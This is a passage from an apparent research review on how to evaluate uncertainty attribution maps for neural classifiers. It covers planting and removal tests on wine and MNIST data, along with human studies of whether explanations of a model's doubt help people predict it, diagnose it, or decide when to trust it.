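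On wine, Integrated Gradients with dropout scored 0.719 in the planting test, so it almost always picked out the altered measurement. Relevance propagation and gradient × input did about as well. The highest possible score was 0.725, the average gain over all 11 features if every altered feature had moved to first place. The maximum is limited because a feature that already ranks first can't improve, and one that ranks second can gain at most 0.5.

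SHAP and LIME scored about −0.5 and −2.0. Random rankings of 11 features would give an average improvement of about −0.65, so SHAP did little better than chance. SHAP's rankings were also almost unrelated from one seed to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.005 under dropout. The metrics mostly detected the two unsuitable methods, as Schiller and colleagues had hoped. Oddly, though, SHAP had the best score of all for relative input stability.

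On digits, the average improvement was negative for every method:

| Attribution method | Dropout | Dropconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | −0.406 | −0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.339 | −0.327 |
| Gradient × input | −0.326 | −0.323 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.144 | −0.170 |

Schiller and colleagues conclude that the inverted patches unexpectedly became less important in the uncertainty maps. Yet the maps were almost perfectly repeatable, with cosine similarities of at least 0.975 and rank correlations of about 1, and they changed little when the input changed slightly. A map can therefore be very stable and still miss a planted change, so stability doesn't show that it explains why a digit is doubtful.

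The stability scores may also overstate how stable the maps are. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25 and is far smaller for an easy digit, so nearly every altered copy probably fell within the tolerance of 0.05. Schiller and colleagues also suggest that the metric may not be sensitive enough for inputs with so many features.

### What a negative rank score means

The rank formula gives more weight to falls than to rises. A pixel that rises from 100th place to 50th scores 0.5, while one that falls from 50th to 100th scores −1, so their average is −0.25 even though they have only swapped places. A fall from 20th to 400th scores −19, and offsetting it takes at least 20 rises because each rise scores less than 1. A negative average therefore doesn't show that most of the inverted patches fell.

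The scores varied widely, which fits this explanation. On digits, their standard deviation was about eight times the size of the average. No score can exceed 1, so a spread that wide must come largely from a few very large falls.

Inverting a patch could easily cause such falls. It turns parts of a white stroke black, and those pixels probably ranked high before. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives them zero attribution in every run, so their variance is zero and they drop to the bottom of the ranking, however much the inversion increased the network's uncertainty. The same happens with gradient × input if black has the value zero. GradientSHAP averages over several baselines, so it can give black pixels some attribution, which might explain why its result was the least bad.

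If this happened, the maps missed part of the planted change because attribution maps usually fail to highlight missing strokes, a problem that has little to do with uncertainty. Separate results for pixels that turned white and pixels that turned black would show whether it did.

### Low agreement between the metrics

Two of Schiller and colleagues' metrics, relative rank improvement and conveyance similarity, are supposed to measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features. Their correlation across examples was always between −0.11 and 0.09 on wine and close to zero on digits. Schiller and colleagues argue that the two metrics capture different aspects of the same property. That is plausible, since one tests for an expected cause and the other for agreement with a formula, but the low correlation means that a good score on one doesn't predict a good score on the other.

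The study also checked whether different attribution methods do well on the same examples. For feature flipping, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.821 on the wine dataset but only 0.036 on the digits dataset. For most other metrics, it was below 0.5. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a metric is bad, because methods that work differently may fail on different images.

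A more worrying problem is that some metrics rank the methods differently from one image to the next. On digits, the correlation between rankings for different images was at least 0.787 for both versions of conveyance similarity, 0.261 for feature flipping and 0.025 for relative rank improvement. GradientSHAP's average lead in the planting test is therefore almost useless for predicting which method would do best on a particular digit.

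In the removal test on the wine dataset with dropout, every method's feature flipping score was above 1. If the curve shows uncertainty relative to its starting value, as Schiller and colleagues' discussion suggests, then removing the features raised uncertainty on average. Either the maps highlighted the wrong features or the replacements created new uncertainty. The score doesn't show which happened, and Schiller and colleagues call for new correctness metrics designed for uncertainty.

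### Whether the inverted patches caused doubt

The planting test works only if an inverted patch makes the network less certain. A white square in the corner of a digit image would look strange to a person but may not affect the network's output. Networks can also be very confident about images unlike their training data, so some inverted patches may even have lowered the variance. An accurate map should then give those patches low scores, which the test would wrongly count as errors.

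The three-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. Its two training runs gave the unfamiliar bright pixel $c$ attributions of 2.1 and −2.1, and the covariance method correctly computes a variance of 4.41. If training had instead shrunk the weight of $c$ to zero in both runs, the pixel would look just as odd to us but would have no effect on either version of the classifier. The method would then correctly give it a variance of zero.

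A network may not rely on the parts of its input that people expect it to. Ju and colleagues, for example, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64% of the time. Anyone who judged its attribution maps by whether they highlighted the question would often have marked accurate maps as wrong.

Schiller and colleagues don't report whether the inverted patches raised the variance, though they suspect their way of altering the images was unsuitable. Mikriukov and colleagues did check, and confirmed that noise raised epistemic uncertainty on their leaf photographs. Wang and colleagues kept only the images whose uncertainty rose most when they pasted in a foreign patch, and even then their best method usually missed the patch. Their result is better evidence that maps can miss a real cause of doubt than the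 result on inverted digits.

The reply therefore weakens the result on digits but doesn't show that the maps work. The reported numbers are consistent with the network having ignored the patches, in which case an accurate map should have ranked them near the bottom, and some stroke pixels would have had to fall there. The numbers are also consistent with the maps having failed to identify patches that the network didn't ignore.

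### A test that would separate the two

To find out whether the map or the network is responsible, experimenters need to measure how much each planted patch affects the network's uncertainty. They can do this by putting back the original pixels, which they still have.

1. Choose images that the network classifies with different levels of confidence, and record the uncertainty of each.
2. Plant a change whose pixels come from a matching image. For example, take a clear 4 and a copy whose top is almost closed like a 9's, and exchange only the pixels around the gap.
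3. Record the uncertainty again, using the same measure that the map is meant to explain.
4. If there are several planted patches, restore them one at a time and record how far the uncertainty falls each time.
5. Compare these falls with the scores that the map gives to the patches.

Suppose a classifier's uncertainty on an image is 0.10, and two planted patches raise it to 0.50. Restoring the original pixels under patch A lowers it to 0.15, while restoring those under patch B lowers it only to 0.48. Patch A has a much larger effect, so a good map should highlight it. Leaving out B shouldn't lower the map's score, even though the experimenter planted both patches.

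With one patch per image, there are four possible results:

| | Map highlights the patch | Map doesn't highlight the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rises | The map found the cause | The map missed the cause |
| Uncertainty doesn't rise | The map raised a false alarm | The map is right, and the network ignored the patch |

Schiller and colleagues' test counts a map as failing whenever it doesn't highlight the change made to an image, even if that change barely raised the classifier's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' test avoids that mistake by dropping images whose uncertainty rose little, but this means it can't detect false alarms, where a map highlights a change that barely raised uncertainty.

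The objection to removal tests also applies here, because restoring a patch is itself a way of scoring features. The test therefore measures agreement with one definition of a cause. If either of two patches is enough to confuse the network, restoring one of them will change nothing, and both will look harmless. Planting the patches separately as well as together would reveal such cases. The objection is weaker here, though, because the restored image is a real one, without the artificial blur and grey squares of ordinary removal tests, and because the comparison with the original is what the map is supposed to explain.

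Reporting the results separately for images the classifier was already unsure about would also cover cases that tests on confidently classified images miss. A patch that makes the classifier unsure about a clear 4 is much easier to find than one more odd stroke in a digit that was already hard to read.

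## Whether explanations help people understand a classifier's doubt

Even a map that highlights the true cause of a classifier's doubt is useful only if a viewer can learn something from it. Suppose a network is unsure about handwritten 4s with closed tops because it saw few of them in training. An explanation could help a viewer in three ways:

- Prediction: the viewer can tell in advance that the network will be unsure about another closed 4.
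- Diagnosis: the viewer can say that the closed top is the cause.
- Decision: the viewer gets better at accepting the network's correct labels and rejecting its wrong ones.

Knowing what causes a classifier's doubt, reading the digit correctly, and judging when to reject the classifier's label are separate abilities. A viewer might know that closed tops cause doubt and still misread the digit, or might sensibly reject doubtful labels without knowing what caused the doubt. Many studies also measure trust or satisfaction, which can rise even if none of these abilities improves.

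### Predicting when a model will be unsure

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on 40 graduate students in machine learning. CLUE changes an uncertain input until the model is confident. The test used records of law students and criminal defendants. For each question, participants saw one example that made the model uncertain and one that didn't, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new case.

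The four versions of the survey differed only in the certain example, which came from CLUE, from a person who had paired uncertain examples with similar certain ones, from a random draw, or from local sensitivity (a single step down the uncertainty gradient). Ten students took each version and answered 18 questions. The table shows how often they were right.

| Source of the certain example | All cases | Model certain | Model uncertain |
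|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% | 71.00% | 96.25% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.22% | 38.00% | 92.50% |
| Random | 61.67% | 31.00% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.78% | 20.90% | 92.50% |

CLUE mainly helped people recognise cases where the model was certain, and these accounted for almost all of its advantage. Students who saw random examples answered "uncertain" for 69% of these cases. The uncertain cases were easy for everyone, probably because a pilot participant had matched each new case with a similar uncertain example.

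The averages imply that the model was certain in 10 of the 18 cases, so a student who always answered "certain" would have scored 56%, more than the local sensitivity group did. Antorán and colleagues conclude that a linear explanation of a nonlinear model can mislead people.

They also ran a small study on images. They kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s from MNIST, then removed 520 crossed 7s and similar digits from the training set, along with 4s that had closed, triangular tops. The resulting model had high epistemic uncertainty about both shapes. Five students saw digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain" and predicted the model's uncertainty about ten new ones, with 67% accuracy. Five others also saw CLUE's changed version of each uncertain digit and reached 88%.

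That result from ten people is promising, but the second group saw extra images and the first group saw no substitutes, such as randomly chosen digits that the model classified with high confidence. The improvement could therefore come partly from seeing more examples of digits that the model classifies easily.

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study with 180 online participants. A simple model predicted people's incomes or whether employees would leave their jobs. Participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

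One group got no explanation, a second saw altered versions of a person's record with the model's confidence for each, and a third saw graphs of how confidence varied with one feature. Both kinds of explanation clearly improved participants' scores. However, the group without an explanation saw no confidence figures, while the explanations sometimes nearly gave away the answer. In one example, confidence was 57.8% for a service worker, 42.1% for a skilled specialist and 30.1% for a manager, and a sample question asked participants to choose between people with those three occupations.

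Participants had more trouble when they had to generalise. Some assumed that confidence rose steadily with job level when it didn't, and some wouldn't extend a trend beyond the values shown in a graph.

### Naming the cause

The MNIST study was well suited to testing whether people could identify why the model was unsure, since Antorán and colleagues knew which shapes they had removed. But they asked students only whether the model would be certain. A student could have answered correctly by noticing that a new digit looked like an uncertain one overall, without identifying the crossed stem or the closed top as the cause.

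Wang, Duell and colleagues give one example of a diagnosis from tabular data. A model wrongly predicted that a man had lung cancer, and their method attributed much of its uncertainty to the feature "smoker". An oncologist said that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that one must know how much he smoked. Uncertainty attributions should provide this kind of insight, but a single comment can't show how often they do.

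People can't rely on their own doubt as a guide to the model's. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight image models with disagreement among human annotators and found rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.55. On half the photographs in one collection, people gave more than one valid label while the models agreed on a single one. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation, although people and models both tended to be less certain about complex images.

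A viewer who blames the smudge on a smudged 8 may be describing why a person would be unsure, rather than why the network is. An explanation has to show the viewer when that guess is wrong, so a study of whether explanations help people diagnose the network's doubt should include images that people find easy but the network is unsure about.

### Deciding about uncertain text

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) directly tested people's decisions about uncertain predictions. Its networks classified product reviews as positive or negative, and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. From each collection, the researchers selected 100 texts that the network had classified with confidence below 0.7, half of them wrongly.

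Participants saw the predicted class, the class probabilities, and up to three pieces of evidence each for and against the prediction. They didn't see the text itself. They then guessed the true class and said whether they were confident. A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unconfident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5.

Some methods selected single words, others short phrases, and one used decision trees that imitated the network. The table shows average scores for most of them.

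| Method | Reviews | Abstracts | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, phrases | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Grad-CAM for text, phrases | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| DeepLift, phrases | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| LIME, words | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| Decision trees, phrases | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| Random phrases | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
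| Random words | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.30 |

Confidently accepting every prediction would score 1 when the network was right and −1 when it was wrong, for an average of 0. Most methods did little better. On the reviews, the best method wasn't significantly better than random words.

Layer-wise relevance propagation with phrases was the only method that did fairly well on both collections. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that its evidence for wrong predictions is unconvincing, so the evidence for the true class stands out. In one case, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science 0.07, but the evidence for physics included phrases about bandit problems and policy gradients. The participant confidently and correctly chose computer science.

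The averages don't fully support this explanation. When the network was wrong about an abstract, relevance propagation scored −0.26, about the same as random phrases at −0.25. Its advantage on abstracts came from helping people confirm correct predictions.

LIME's results show that tests on confident predictions can be a poor guide to how well a method explains uncertain ones. In a separate task, participants guessed the class of a confidently classified text from its evidence alone, and LIME had the best score, about 0.7 on both collections. On uncertain texts, it scored close to zero. One reviewer complained that a tool's handles "didn't fit comfortably", and LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence that the review was positive, which a reader who couldn't see the surrounding words would probably accept.

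### Deciding about uncertain images

Nguyen and colleagues tested ordinary attribution maps with 320 lay participants, who saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw one of four aids: a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which finds a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high), a map from an object detector that does not use the classifier, or three similar training photographs from the predicted class.

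The table shows their accuracy on photographs that the classifier labeled with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of these labels were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.63% | 52.42% |
| Grad-CAM | 75.24% | 58.08% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 70.97% | 51.72% |
| Object detector | 72.05% | 56.22% |
| Similar photographs | 71.11% | 50.00% |

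Grad-CAM had the best result on both collections, but each figure is based on only about 200 answers. Its leads of 1.6 points on ImageNet and 5.7 points on dogs could easily be due to chance. The object detector's map improved accuracy on dogs by 3.8 points, although it contained no information about the classifier. With Grad-CAM, participants rejected only 35% of the wrong breed labels, compared with 33% without it.

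Nguyen and colleagues dropped gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. For the methods they kept, the usual localisation scores correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with how well people did. A map that scores well on an automatic test may therefore be no more helpful to a viewer than one that scores poorly.

Explanations can also make people too willing to agree with a model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested more than 1,500 participants, who worked with AI systems about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved decisions when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the net benefit was minimal.

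Simply showing people where a model is unsure can work better. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to correct the boxes a detector had drawn around objects in driving scenes. For half of the comparison, the edges of each box were blue where the detector was certain of their position and red where it wasn't.

With the colours, the average overlap between the corrected and true boxes rose from 88.28% to 88.98%, and the time per image fell from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds. The overall gain in speed was borderline, but both gains were clearer on harder images. Without the colours, participants more often adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the uncertain ones alone.

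These participants made better decisions without learning why the detector was unsure. Their task made this easier because the detector was unsure where an edge was, and the colour marked that edge. When a classifier is unsure which of two breeds a dog is, the viewer can't work out what to correct from seeing the dog highlighted.

### Trust without better understanding

In Le and colleagues' study, both trust and understanding rose when participants got an explanation. But in the income task, graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than examples did, without a significant difference in understanding. The study didn't measure decisions. An earlier version, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), also left them to future work.

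Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied 196 participants' trust in two digit classifiers with the same stated accuracy. One classifier was uncertain about fewer digits, and those looked badly written, while the other was often uncertain about neat digits. One group of participants saw a few examples and a map of the whole dataset that marked digits as certain or uncertain.

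Participants trusted the first classifier more, as Newen and colleagues had hoped. When asked why, 36 mentioned the number of uncertain digits and 29 mentioned the examples. That number can be misleading, because an overconfident classifier would also have few uncertain digits. Participants who saw the visual explanation weren't significantly more satisfied or trusting than a group that saw only accuracy figures.

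Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found the reverse, with better corrections but no significant change in satisfaction. Neither higher trust nor a participant's report that an explanation was helpful can therefore substitute for measuring decisions.

### Uncertainty maps shown to medical experts

Wang, Duell and colleagues showed uncertainty attribution maps to five medical experts, who each looked at images of nine blood cells. The experts first saw the cell, the predicted type and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the map and said whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence.

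Before seeing the maps, the experts agreed with 12 of the 30 wrong predictions they were shown, so the score alone didn't prevent overreliance. The maps tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Wang, Duell and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust.

The study can't show that the maps improved the experts' judgement. It included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so a map that merely reinforced the uncertainty score would have produced the same pattern. It also didn't compare the maps with ordinary attribution maps or random ones, and the experts didn't make a final diagnosis after seeing the map.

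Results were mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, which is when people most need a warning. In four of these responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction because the map matched the expert's own sources of uncertainty.

None of the studies described here tested whether uncertainty attribution maps for images help people predict when a classifier will be unsure, identify why it is unsure, or make more accurate decisions. The only direct evidence is self-reported changes in confidence among five experts.

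The altered MNIST data could be used to test whether explanations help people identify the shapes a network finds difficult and predict its uncertainty about new digits. Participants would see uncertainty maps, random maps or CLUE's images before doing both tasks. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions would require harder images, such as blood cells, because most people can read a crossed 7 without help.
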